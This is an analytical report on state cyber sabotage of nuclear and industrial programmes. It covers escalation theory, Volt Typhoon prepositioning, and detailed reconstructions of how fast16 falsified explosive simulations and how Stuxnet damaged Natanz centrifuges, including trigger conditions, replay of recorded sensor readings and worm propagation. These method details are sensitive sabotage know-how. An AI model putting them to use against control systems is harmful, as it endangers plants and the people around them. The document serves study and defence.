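# Cyber Operations Against Nuclear and Industrial Programmes and Their Escalation Risk

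## What these operations are and what escalation means

A cyber operation is any action that a state or its agents take through computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. Cyber sabotage is a cyber operation meant to make equipment, calculations or processes fail, rather than to steal information. Since about 2005, hackers, most of them probably working for states, have used it against uranium enrichment, nuclear weapons research, power grids, oil companies and factories. Sabotage appeals to governments because it may set a rival back without dropping a bomb, but the rival may respond with something worse. That risk depends partly on what a hidden intruder can do inside a plant and partly on how the victim interprets the intrusion.

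### Spying, prepositioning and sabotage

A spy breaks into a network to copy information and hopes nobody ever notices, while a saboteur breaks in to damage something. Prepositioning falls between the two. It means gaining hidden access to a system now in order to be able to disrupt it later, which may be years away or may never happen.

The same break-in can serve all three purposes. Herbert Lin, in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), describes every such operation as a combination of access, a vulnerability and a payload. He compares the target to a filing cabinet, where access is a way of reaching it, the vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, and the payload is whatever the burglar does with the papers. Spies and saboteurs use the same access paths and vulnerabilities, and "the only difference is the payload they carry". Spying also needs a channel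 for sending back the stolen data. If that channel works in both directions, the hackers can replace the payload remotely, turning a program that only collected data into one that wipes files.

The hackers behind Ukraine's first blackout may have started out gathering intelligence and only later turned to attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how hacking could turn a crisis between the United States and China into fighting, cites some evidence for this.

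An intruder's targets and behaviour give defenders clues to its purpose. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, about a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon. The group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept access to some of them for at least five years. It did little there except explore and return for fresh passwords. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved on to another. Neither the targets nor the behaviour fitted ordinary espionage, so the US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption. The Transportation Security Administration, in *US and international partners publish cybersecurity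 advisory* (2024), described a wider Chinese shift from espionage towards prepositioning. The access seems to have lasted. The Washington Times (2026) reported a US government statement in May 2026 that Chinese hackers had placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure.

Inferring an intruder's purpose from the choice of target works well for a water company, which holds few secrets worth five years of spying. It works much less well for an enrichment plant or a weapons laboratory, where the intruder could plausibly want to steal designs or sabotage machines.

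### How a control system works, and two ways to sabotage it

An industrial control system is the set of computers that run the machines in a physical process, such as pumps, turbines or centrifuges. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023).

Suppose a tank of chemicals has to stay at 80 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer that directly drives the machinery. The controller compares the reading with its target. If the tank is too hot, the controller opens a valve to let in cooling water, and the sensor measures again. This loop repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process. An operator uses a screen to watch the temperature and can change the target there. Dangerous plants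 usually also have a safety system, a separate control system that shuts the plant down when conditions become dangerous, for instance if the tank passes 120 degrees.

A saboteur who rewrites the controller's program can change what the machine does, for example by making it close the cooling valve as the tank heats up. On its own this is a fairly crude attack, because the operator will see the temperature climb and step in, and if the operator doesn't, the safety system should act.

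An attacker can instead change what operators believe the machine is doing. For example, the screen might show a steady 80 degrees while the tank is at 65. The plant keeps running, but batch after batch comes out wrong, and the staff look for the cause elsewhere because they trust the temperature reading.

The two methods work best together. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, changed how the machines ran while replaying recorded normal readings to the operators (Van Dine 2017, *After Stuxnet*). The older program fast16 used only deception. It touched no machinery and was designed to give engineers wrong results on working computers. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the program's makers built it to tamper with computer simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

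Safety systems are a separate target. Disabling one causes no damage by itself, but it removes the barrier that would stop a later fault or attack from hurting people.

### Air gaps and the need for reconnaissance

Operators of sensitive plants often rely on an air gap, the physical separation of a network from the internet. An air gap stops the easiest attacks, but people and equipment still have to cross it. According to CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, a case summary from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, the malware probably reached Natanz on a USB stick that somebody carried in, knowingly or not. Some networks are also isolated only part of the time. Lin's example is a submarine whose office network is cut off at sea but may connect to the internet in port.

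Van Dine, who worked on nuclear security at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thought the nuclear industry trusted air gaps, firewalls and antivirus tools too much. One of her examples was a German power plant where staff found malware designed to give outsiders remote access and search for passwords. Governments still recommend separation. In 2026 CISA and its Australian counterpart advised operators to prepare to physically isolate vital control systems because of prepositioning. Both positions seem right, because an air gap will not keep out a determined state but does cut the channel that attackers would use to watch and correct their code. Code that crosses the gap has to work largely unaided, so the attackers need to know the plant very well before they send it.

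That knowledge is hard to get. According to Lin, a precise attack may require knowing the processor model, the exact version of the operating system, its history of security patches and which devices are plugged in. Satellites cannot photograph any of this, so much of the work has to happen inside the target's own network. The result is rarely reusable. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* points out that nobody could have used the Stuxnet code against North Korean centrifuges. The same study quotes an after-action review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine that rated the attackers' long reconnaissance above their tools and expertise. Iranian hackers likewise spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco before they struck in 2012.

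A state that waits for a crisis before breaking into a rival's systems will almost certainly be too late to sabotage them. States that want that option have to break in during peacetime, so their rivals keep finding intruders in systems that are not yet in dispute.

An attacker who will settle for any victim has an easier job than one who wants to stop a particular plant such as Natanz, and can still do physical damage. Because so many controllers are reachable from the internet, attacks without preparation now look more dangerous than they did in 2020, when *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reasonably treated them as feeble and gave Iran's flooding of American bank websites in 2012 as the example. On April 7, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, six US agencies confirmed that Iranian hackers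 were exploiting such devices in the water, energy and government sectors, causing some disruption and financial loss. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists burst pipes, spoiled food and fires at Western companies and utilities. YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026) reported that attackers reached the refrigeration of 700 supermarkets in France through exposed controllers, and that the French government blamed Iran.

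### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a step that takes a conflict beyond the intensity or scope the parties had treated as the limit. The limit depends on each party's perception, and one side may care a great deal about a limit the other is unaware of. Strategists classify escalation by what the side taking the step intended.

In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line. In 1917, for example, Germany resumed sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, a practice it had curbed under American pressure. Its leaders knew this crossed a line and hoped it would win the war, but the United States then joined the other side.

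Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it does not expect the other side to see as crossing a limit. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after Washington had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China intervened, and the war went on for more than two years.

Escalation is accidental when nobody in charge intended the act. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

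A threat of punishment can prevent only deliberate escalation. It cannot deter a government from crossing a line it does not know about, so someone has to tell that government where the line is. Preventing accidental escalation requires better equipment and clearer orders.

Hidden access could plausibly lead to inadvertent escalation. Lin points out that two states may disagree about when an attack began, because the intruder dates it from when the code does damage and the victim dates it from when the intruder planted the code. In a crisis, the victim will also search its networks harder than usual. It may then find code that has been there for years and conclude that an attack is about to start. Lin adds a fourth form, "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting, for example by attacking one of them and making the other appear responsible.

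A conflict can also escalate in two ways. It can intensify within cyberspace, as when rival states deface each other's websites one year, wipe each other's computers the next and later black out each other's cities, all without firing a shot. Or it can move from cyber to military force, as when a state answers a blackout with a missile. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) distinguishes between the two and lists the reverse case, in which the threat of war tempts states into bolder hacking. It also gives a reason for calm: governments may find cyber attacks less threatening than other kinds because they kill no one, do temporary harm and stay secret. So a growing list of cyber attacks shows rising intensity but does not by itself show that such attacks lead to war.

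### Why hazardous programmes are a special case

The last paragraph's case for calm depends on sabotage being bloodless, reversible and quiet. Each of these is less certain when the target is a nuclear or other hazardous programme.

Physical danger is the plainest difference. Van Dine judged that Stuxnet never put lives or the environment at risk. But tampering with a power reactor's controls might release radiation beyond the site, and switching off alarms or altering stock records could hide the theft of nuclear material. Legal protection was thin when Van Dine wrote. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2016 index, 20 of the 47 countries with weapons-usable material or high-consequence nuclear facilities scored zero for their cyber security rules. The index measured only written law, so actual practice may have been better or worse.

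Lin observes that outsiders often cannot see the direct damage from a cyber attack and have to weigh rival claims without photographs of it. A secret programme makes this worse, because its owners will not publish their losses or invite foreign investigators in. Announcing which systems they regard as off limits would prevent inadvertent escalation, but they have good reason not to, since it would also tell an enemy where they are weak.

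The risk of escalation also depends on the programme's purpose. A government that sees nuclear weapons as its protection against invasion may treat sabotage of them as a threat to its survival, and may suspect that the sabotage is preparation for a military strike. Analysts worry most about a state discovering an intruder in its nuclear command networks during a crisis. If those networks also serve its conventional forces, an overlap strategists call entanglement, the intruder may have had no interest in the nuclear forces.

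### Timeline, 2005–2026

- 2005: Unknown programmers produce fast16, by the date that researchers give in Security Affairs' *Fast16*.
- 2009–2010: Stuxnet damages centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran replaces about 1,000 of them, according to a report that CCDCOE cites.
- 2012: Iranian hackers attack the computer networks of Saudi Aramco.
- 2015: Hackers cause a blackout in Ukraine after long reconnaissance of the grid.
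- 2016: A second blackout in Ukraine follows, this time with custom code that automates part of the attack.
- 2017: The Russian operation NotPetya causes damage that *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* puts at a reported $10 billion or more.
- 2017: Triton, malware written for safety systems, leads to a shutdown at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.
- 2023: The United States and its partners make Volt Typhoon's activity public in May.
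- April 2026: US agencies confirm Iranian disruption of internet-facing industrial devices.
- October 2026: Bloomberg describes a run of Russia-linked sabotage at Western factories, water facilities and food companies since the invasion of Ukraine, as Meduza summarises it.
- November 2026: YAC News reports the attack on refrigeration at 700 French supermarkets.

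## Malware built against Iran's nuclear work, as its code shows

Fast16 and Stuxnet are the two best-documented tools of nuclear sabotage. Most of what outsiders know about how they worked comes from reverse engineering, or working out what a program does from its machine code. Fast16 only falsified calculations, so unlike Stuxnet it probably left no wreckage for inspectors to count. The code supports quite detailed conclusions about both, but specialists who have read it still disagree on some basic matters, such as whether fast16's victims thought their work was going badly or well.

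### Finding out what fast16 was for

In October 2017, somebody uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs, where it went unnoticed for two years. The journalist Kim Zetter tells the story in Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, found the sample in 2019, having seen the name in leaked American intelligence tools. He and Vitaly Kamluk, an independent researcher, then failed for years to work out what it did, until they tried using AI.

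SentinelLABS, the firm's research arm, published the researchers' findings in April 2026 as *fast16*. The researchers could see that the malware altered the results of high-precision calculations, but not which calculations. To narrow it down, they used the malware's internal patterns to search a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese structural engineering program; and MOHID, which models water systems. These matches did not establish the malware's purpose. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) quoted a press description of possible effects ranging from faulty research to "catastrophic damage to real-world equipment".

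Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis that soon followed, reconstructed the curve that fast16 applied to its victim's numbers. Fast16 left the numbers unchanged up to a certain value. Above it they fell along a straight line, and beyond a second point they stayed at a fixed low level. Reversemode knew the values on the horizontal axis but not their unit, and doubted that anyone would ever identify the physical process.

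In May Symantec reported that the axis was density in grams per cubic centimetre, and confirmed that fast16 targeted LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN. In hindsight, Reversemode already had a good clue, because one of the constants on that axis was 19.0, roughly the density of ordinary uranium metal.

### How fast16 got into the calculation

Fast16 had a carrier program, which moved from machine to machine, and a driver, which did the sabotage. The carrier searched for other Windows computers on the same local network and copied itself to them over shared folders, using the logged-on user's rights and weak administrator passwords. It ignored addresses outside the network, so it was much less likely than an ordinary worm to turn up where its operators did not want it. It did not install itself on machines where it found any of 18 security products. The carrier could hold several spreading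 modules, which SentinelLABS calls "wormlets", but the recovered sample used only one.

The driver ran inside Windows and loaded when the computer started. It sat between the disk and every program that read from it. When an engineer opened LS-DYNA, the driver compared the code being loaded into memory with a table of 101 rules, each describing a short sequence of instructions. Where a rule matched, the driver either noted a memory address or inserted a jump to its own code. The engineer therefore ran an altered LS-DYNA, although the file on the disk was unchanged.

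A rule written for one build of a program will usually miss the next, because the machine code changes. Symantec sorted the 101 rules into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. The makers therefore knew which versions their targets used, and seem to have kept track when the targets changed versions. Zero Day adds that the code may also fit a third simulation program, which Symantec's researchers could not identify.

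Even inside a program it targeted, fast16 usually did nothing. In the LS-DYNA attack that Symantec labels Mechanism B, the inserted code first checked that the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. It then waited until certain quantities in the simulation had reached five times their starting values, and acted only when the material's density reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre (g/cm³). According to Symantec, uranium gets that dense only when the explosives in an implosion weapon compress it.

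These conditions also helped hide the malware. A car-crash simulation on the same computer would have given correct results. An engineer who suspected a faulty installation and ran a standard test problem would probably have found nothing wrong.

### A worked example of the tampering

Mechanism B altered stress, which here means the pressure with which the material pushes back as the explosion squeezes it. At 30 g/cm³ the program reported the true stress. From there the reported share fell in a straight line, on course to reach 1 percent at 60 g/cm³. It therefore dropped 99 percentage points over 30 units of density, or 3.3 points per unit:

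reported share of true stress = 100% − 3.3% × (density − 30)

At 33 g/cm³ this gives 100 − 9.9, or about 90 percent of the true value, and at 40 g/cm³ it gives 67 percent. A simulation did not have to reach densities near 60 g/cm³, because that figure only sets the slope.

The gradual start avoids a sudden jump on the engineers' graphs. The AUTODYN attack used the same method with several slopes, depending on the build. At 33 g/cm³, the gentlest slope would have left about 94 percent of the true value and the steepest 73 percent. Symantec also describes a cruder routine, Mechanism A, which an attentive engineer would very likely have noticed because it cut its outputs to a tenth as soon as an input value fell between 30 and 65.

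A false stress value also corrupts later results, because these simulations advance in tiny time steps and the stress at one step helps determine how the material moves in the next. If the reported stress is a tenth too low, the simulated metal gives way more easily than real metal would. Symantec ran a tampered simulation up to a density of 33 g/cm³ and found more compression than there should have been.

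### Why a second computer gave the same wrong answer

SentinelLABS notes that an engineer could normally defeat this kind of sabotage by running the calculation again on another machine, and thinks this is why the makers combined the driver with a program that spread by itself. If every computer in the building is infected, they all give the same wrong answer, and the second run seems to confirm the first. The same problem could affect any large computation that people check only on machines they manage together, including AI training.

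The protection was incomplete, because a computer running one of the 18 security products would have stayed clean and produced different results from its neighbours. A machine on another network, or a simulation program that the rules did not cover, would also have produced different results. An experiment with real explosives would have been a better check than any of these. But David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programmes, told Zero Day that Iran's weapons research probably continued after 2003 without physical tests. If so, the engineers had little except their simulations to rely on.

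### Did the engineers see failure, success or nonsense?

The same false stress can mislead an engineer in opposite directions. The design looks like a failure on a graph of pressure, because the explosives seem not to have squeezed the core hard enough, but it looks better than it is on a graph of density, because the softened metal appears to compress further than it really would.

Zero Day, citing Symantec researchers Vikram Thakur and Eric Chien, reports that the tampering made a sound design appear to fail in simulations, which would have led engineers to add explosive or rework their mathematics unnecessarily. Albright agrees and thinks the damage was wasted time and low morale. He "highly doubts" that the bad numbers were ever used in hardware that then blew up unexpectedly, which was one of the fears in April. Reversemode's early guess that engineers would have overestimated a material's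 strength also fits poorly with Symantec's finding that the tampering made the simulated material softer.

Symantec is more cautious in its written analysis than its researchers were in the interview. It leaves open false failure, false success and statistical anomalies, and argues that any of them would probably have delayed a weapon. It also notes that changing a single output makes a simulation internally inconsistent, which an expert might notice. Albright thought a reduction of 1 to 5 percent would not have looked unusual on the graph. Under Mechanism B, however, the reduction passes 5 percent at about 31.5 g/cm³, so only runs that barely crossed the trigger would have stayed within that range.

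The rule groups offer a little more evidence, because the makers added rules for an older build of the software after rules for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers got strange results, blamed the new version and went back to the old one, and that the attackers then added rules for it. Engineers who were pleased with a false success would have had little reason to go back, so the sequence counts against false success and fits either failure or visible anomalies. This evidence is weak, though, because people also return to old software for ordinary reasons, and the attackers may have learned late that some computers had never been updated.

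### Whether fast16 came before Stuxnet

SentinelLABS calls fast16 the first operation of its kind and dates it at least five years before Stuxnet. Symantec puts the gap at about two years. Zero Day argues that there was hardly any gap, and that the two belonged to one campaign if the United States or Israel was behind both. The estimates differ mostly because they count to different events in Stuxnet's history.

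The recovered fast16 files carry compilation dates from June 6 to August 30, 2005. Stuxnet's makers registered the web addresses of its control servers about nine weeks later, on November 3. According to Zero Day, they tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006, and a Dutch agent installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. It became publicly known in June 2010. The gap between fast16 and Stuxnet is nearly the five years given by SentinelLABS if measured to Stuxnet's discovery, and the two years given by Symantec if measured to its installation.

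Compilation dates can be false. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that most of the dates in the oldest known Stuxnet sample pointed to around 2001, and judged them unreliable (*Stuxnet 0.5*, 2013). Fast16's dates look more trustworthy because its three components are dated a few weeks apart and the dates fit the versions of Windows it ran on.

Fast16 may well be older than the files found so far. If its makers added the rule groups one at a time as their targets changed software, they had already followed up to ten builds of that software by August 2005, and earlier copies must have been in use before then, though nobody has found one. Fast16 probably went into operation before Stuxnet, but Stuxnet was in preparation by the end of 2005, so Zero Day's account of overlapping efforts is closer to the truth than a five-year gap.

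The case that Iran was the target is good but circumstantial. Fast16's code identifies a physics problem but not a place. Albright points to Iran because of the timing, the access the makers needed and the focus on uranium, but he does not rule out North Korea or Syria. He also says academic publications show that Iranians were using both LS-DYNA and AUTODYN at the time. SentinelLABS also cites public reporting on Iranian modelling. In that reporting, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) lists many recent Iranian studies that probably breach the 2015 nuclear agreement's ban on simulating nuclear explosive devices. Because these studies are recent, they are poor evidence of what Iranian computers were running in 2005.

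American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies thought the work had resumed in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly on computers. An attack on Iranian simulations in 2005 would make sense if he is right, or if the attackers believed the same thing.

### Stuxnet's first method: raising the pressure

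The gas centrifuges at Natanz separate out the useful isotope of uranium by spinning uranium gas very fast inside thin-walled rotors. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, used an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and it broke often.

*To kill a centrifuge* (2013), by the control-system security specialist Langner, explains how the plant coped with failing centrifuges. Iran could build them faster than they crashed, and it designed a protection system to keep the rest running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves cut it off from the pipes so that staff could replace it. Cutting off several in the same stage raised the gas pressure, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the surplus gas.

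The earliest known version of Stuxnet, which somebody submitted to a scanning service in November 2007, used this protection system for its attack. It infected the Siemens controllers that ran the valves. McDonald and colleagues report that it first read the labels the plant's engineers had given their valves and sensors. It looked for cascades (groups of connected centrifuges) with 164 machines in 15 stages, and picked the six that matched best. Then it waited for the plant to settle, which could take about a month. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days.

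When the conditions were right, the malware recorded the plant's sensor readings for 21 seconds and played the recording in a loop, so the plant looked normal to operators. The controller's legitimate program kept running, but it received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

While the recording played, Stuxnet shut the valves on most of the centrifuges, 110 of the 164 in each cascade according to the sum of McDonald and colleagues' stage-by-stage figures. It left the valves open on all 24 centrifuges in the stage where fresh gas enters, so gas kept arriving but could not get out. The exhaust valves should have released it, but Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the devices controlling those valves read any pressure as normal.

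Once the pressure had passed five times the expected level or a time limit of up to about two hours had run out, the code opened most of the remaining valves. It blocked all changes for about seven minutes, then reset itself and went back to waiting.

Specialists disagree about the purpose of this attack. McDonald and colleagues stress that five times the normal pressure could do serious damage and might even turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers took care to avoid solidifying the gas, because that would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He concludes that the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, probably some time after the attack. Although allowing five times the normal pressure was still aggressive, the code seems to favour Langner's view, because it stops by itself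 after a set period instead of running until the cascade fails.

### Stuxnet's later method: changing the speed

The Stuxnet that became famous used a different and much simpler method. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) traces its first version to June 2009. It attacked smaller Siemens controllers, which governed frequency converters, the power supplies that set a motor's speed. It acted only if it found at least 33 converters from two particular manufacturers, one Finnish and one in Tehran. After that it followed a cycle:

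1. For about 13 days it watched the converters to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz).
2. It raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume.
3. About 27 days later it lowered the frequency to 2 Hz, almost a standstill, and brought it back up to 1,064 Hz. This took 50 minutes.
4. After another 27 days or so it started again with 1,410 Hz.

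A frequency of 1,410 Hz corresponds to 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above the 63,000 that Langner gives as the IR-1's normal speed. Stress in a spinning wall grows with the square of its speed, so this increase raises the stress by about 80 percent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* calculated that the rotor wall would then move at 443 metres per second, the limit of what its aluminium could stand. A rotor would probably fly apart at this speed, but 15 minutes may have been too short to reach it. Langner also doubts that the first burst destroyed many machines, since the makers planned a different attack on the surviving machines a month later.

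Slowing an IR-1 rotor was also dangerous because the rotor vibrates at certain critical speeds below full speed and may break each time it passes through one. Taking it down to 2 Hz and back up forced it through all of them twice.

Langner points out that only the pressure attack replayed a loop of recorded readings, though many accounts attribute the loop to the speed attack as well. The speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal figure. That figure looked right because a centrifuge is supposed to run at constant speed.

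This disguise was much riskier, because experienced engineers would sooner or later notice that a control program had been suspended for up to an hour. The malware also started its attack on neighbouring controllers almost simultaneously. Langner says that staff could have heard 164 or more centrifuges wind down and start up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

### How Stuxnet got out of Natanz

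The early version spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Somebody had to carry or send an infected file to another engineer, who had to open it, so the malware stayed mostly among people who worked on such equipment.

The 2009 and 2010 versions could spread far more freely, through USB sticks, shared folders, a flaw in Windows printing and several other routes, including to computers without Siemens software. They exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and used stolen digital certificates to make their drivers look legitimate. The attackers probably needed some of these methods to reach the computers that programmed the controllers, because those computers were usually not connected to any network.

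Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it infected, which let Symantec trace its spread. Using samples gathered by early 2011, the researchers traced 12,000 infections to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case, the malware infected its first computer only 12 hours after its makers compiled it. Stuxnet then spread beyond those organisations through their business partners, and the 12,000 infections covered 1,800 network domains. By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran. The true number was higher, because the count included only computers that could contact the control servers.

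Hardly any of these computers had the right controllers attached, so the sabotage code stayed inactive on nearly all of them. But Stuxnet's wide spread led to its discovery because, according to Zero Day, it crashed some computers outside Natanz. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, reported it on June 17, 2010.

### Why the attackers changed method

Strangely, the cruder attack came second. Symantec's dossier described leftover pieces of the pressure attack in the 2010 code as unfinished. Langner first thought that the two attacks ran together, and later that the cruder one had come first. The 2007 version, discovered later, contained the complete pressure attack, which showed that both readings were wrong.

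Langner offers several explanations for the new version. The pressure attack may have achieved nothing, or destroyed more than its makers wanted. It was so finely adjusted to the plant that small changes there could disable it, and Iran did change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. The attackers may also have lost their means of putting the malware directly on the right computers, which would explain why the new version had to spread by itself to reach them.

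Langner's larger claim is that the attackers came to see Natanz as a field test of a new kind of weapon and cared less about being discovered. In his account, new people with large stocks of Windows flaws took over from a small circle of control-system experts. Exposure might even have been welcome, since it would show the world what the United States could do. Langner calls it "a stretch" to say that the attackers wanted to be caught, but thinks they accepted the risk.

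The practical explanations seem stronger. A changing plant and the loss of a route inside are enough to explain a simpler attack that spreads more aggressively. McDonald and colleagues similarly think the pressure attack probably did not fully meet its makers' goals. They do support one part of Langner's account, that the early and later versions rest on two code bases different enough to suggest different developers. This is decent evidence of a new team, but a new team could have had the same aims.

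### What the code can and cannot establish

The code is most informative about the target, at least for readers who already know something about it. The early version of Stuxnet searched for equipment labels in the range A21 to A28, and public descriptions of Natanz use A24, A26 and A28 for its cascade halls. The later version returned the motors to 1,064 Hz, the IR-1's nominal frequency. Yet the summary of Symantec's dossier gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of what Stuxnet might be attacking. Nuclear specialists were needed to recognise the numbers, and Symantec relied on help from their institute to understand fast16.

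The attackers' intent is harder to infer from the code, but what they left out can help show it. Langner notes that the speed attack could easily have disabled the plant's protection system with a small piece of code the attackers had already written. They left it out of the speed attack, so they were probably not trying to wreck everything at once.

Both programs also required rare skills. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, besides testers and managers, and that they needed a replica of the plant's control equipment to practise on. Fast16's makers had to understand explosives modelling, the inner workings of Windows and the machine code of commercial software written by others. SentinelLABS found that Fast16 contained traces of a record-keeping system that Unix programmers used in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests experienced engineers from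 a government or military background.

This level of skill suggests that a state was responsible, but it does not show which state or who gave the order. CCDCOE records no official claim of responsibility for Stuxnet by any government.

The code also cannot show whether the sabotage worked. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner concedes that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause, in a plant where centrifuges broke constantly anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* judged that Stuxnet failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number quietly. There is even less evidence of fast16's effects. International inspectors were counting the centrifuges at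 Natanz, but it is unclear whether fast16's victims ever found the malware.

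## How much delay the sabotage caused

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear sites, kept visiting Natanz while Stuxnet was probably active there. Every few months they reported how many cascades Iran had installed and how many were enriching uranium. These counts are the best outside evidence of what the malware did. They show serious trouble in the winter of 2009–2010, but the plant's output rose by about half over the following year. Estimates of the delay therefore range from almost nothing to two years.

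### What the inspectors counted

By late 2009 Iran had put centrifuges in three sections of the plant, A24, A26 and A28. A cascade of 164 machines was either enriching, with uranium gas flowing through it, or under vacuum, which usually meant that the machines were spinning empty, or out of use. Most of the visible trouble was in A26. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), from later reports under the same title, and for the summer of 2009 from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

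| Cascades in A26 | Enriching | Under vacuum | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The important change came between November and January. The IAEA's February 2010 report noted only that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" in eleven cascades, which hold 1,804 machines at most. Albright and colleagues concluded that about 1,000 machines, or roughly six cascades' worth, had broken and been replaced. The inspectors published no count of broken machines, so this figure is an estimate, but footage from their cameras gives it some support. Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (2011) that over about six months the cameras filmed workers hauling away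 crates of broken equipment. Hundreds of new machines then arrived, according to Daily Alert's summary of the same article, *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011).

The number of machines installed at the plant fell only slightly, from 8,692 in November to 8,610 at the end of January. The January total equals 52 and a half cascades, so the inspectors must have gone on counting the eleven disconnected cascades as installed, and the losses don't show up in the total.

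The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* drew attention to this anomaly in February 2010, four months before Stuxnet became public, so the anomaly was not found by people looking for the malware's effects. The supplement suggested that the cascades had run into significant problems. Iran did not have to explain the disconnections to the inspectors.

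### How much ordinary breakage would explain

Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 percent of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a normal year. At that rate, about 870 of 8,692 machines would fail in a year, 220 in the three months between the November and January counts, and 435 in the six months that Warrick describes. A loss of 1,000 is therefore two to five times what ordinary breakage would produce, and the losses were concentrated in one section.

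Iran may also have filled A26 with badly made machines. Albright and colleagues doubt this because A24, built earlier, ran fairly well, and because a bad batch should have failed sooner. They considered whether A24 secretly contained better machines from the Khan network, but they knew of no evidence for such a transfer, which would have required up to 2,500 more machines than Iran and Pakistan had acknowledged.

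The timing is a small problem for the Stuxnet explanation. A26 had already lost two enriching cascades by August 2009. The version of Stuxnet that attacked rotor speed dated only from June, and Albright and colleagues thought it could have taken months to reach the controllers. The early decline probably had another cause, unless the older pressure attack was responsible. Albright and colleagues also found no confirmation that Natanz used the Finnish and Iranian frequency converters that the malware looked for, and the inspectors did not know which makes were installed there.

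Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", but Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran the nuclear programme, said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

Stuxnet probably broke several hundred centrifuges, since normal failures would account for only 200 to 400 of the estimated 1,000 that Iran removed. But Iran may also have removed some healthy ones. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012, citing interviews with officials, that the Iranians shut down whole cascades to search them for sabotage.

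In December 2010, Langner predicted that the true damage was far greater than 984 centrifuges, the exact number in six cascades, and that the next inspection would settle the question. That inspection found no sign of a larger loss. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) reports that it found about 8,000 centrifuges installed and up to 5,184 enriching, more than before the trouble began.

### What 1,000 idle machines cost

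Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Jones uses a figure of 0.89 SWU a year for each IR-1. If 1,000 machines stood idle for six months in a plant with 8,692, the loss would be:

- Work lost: 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.5 = 445 SWU
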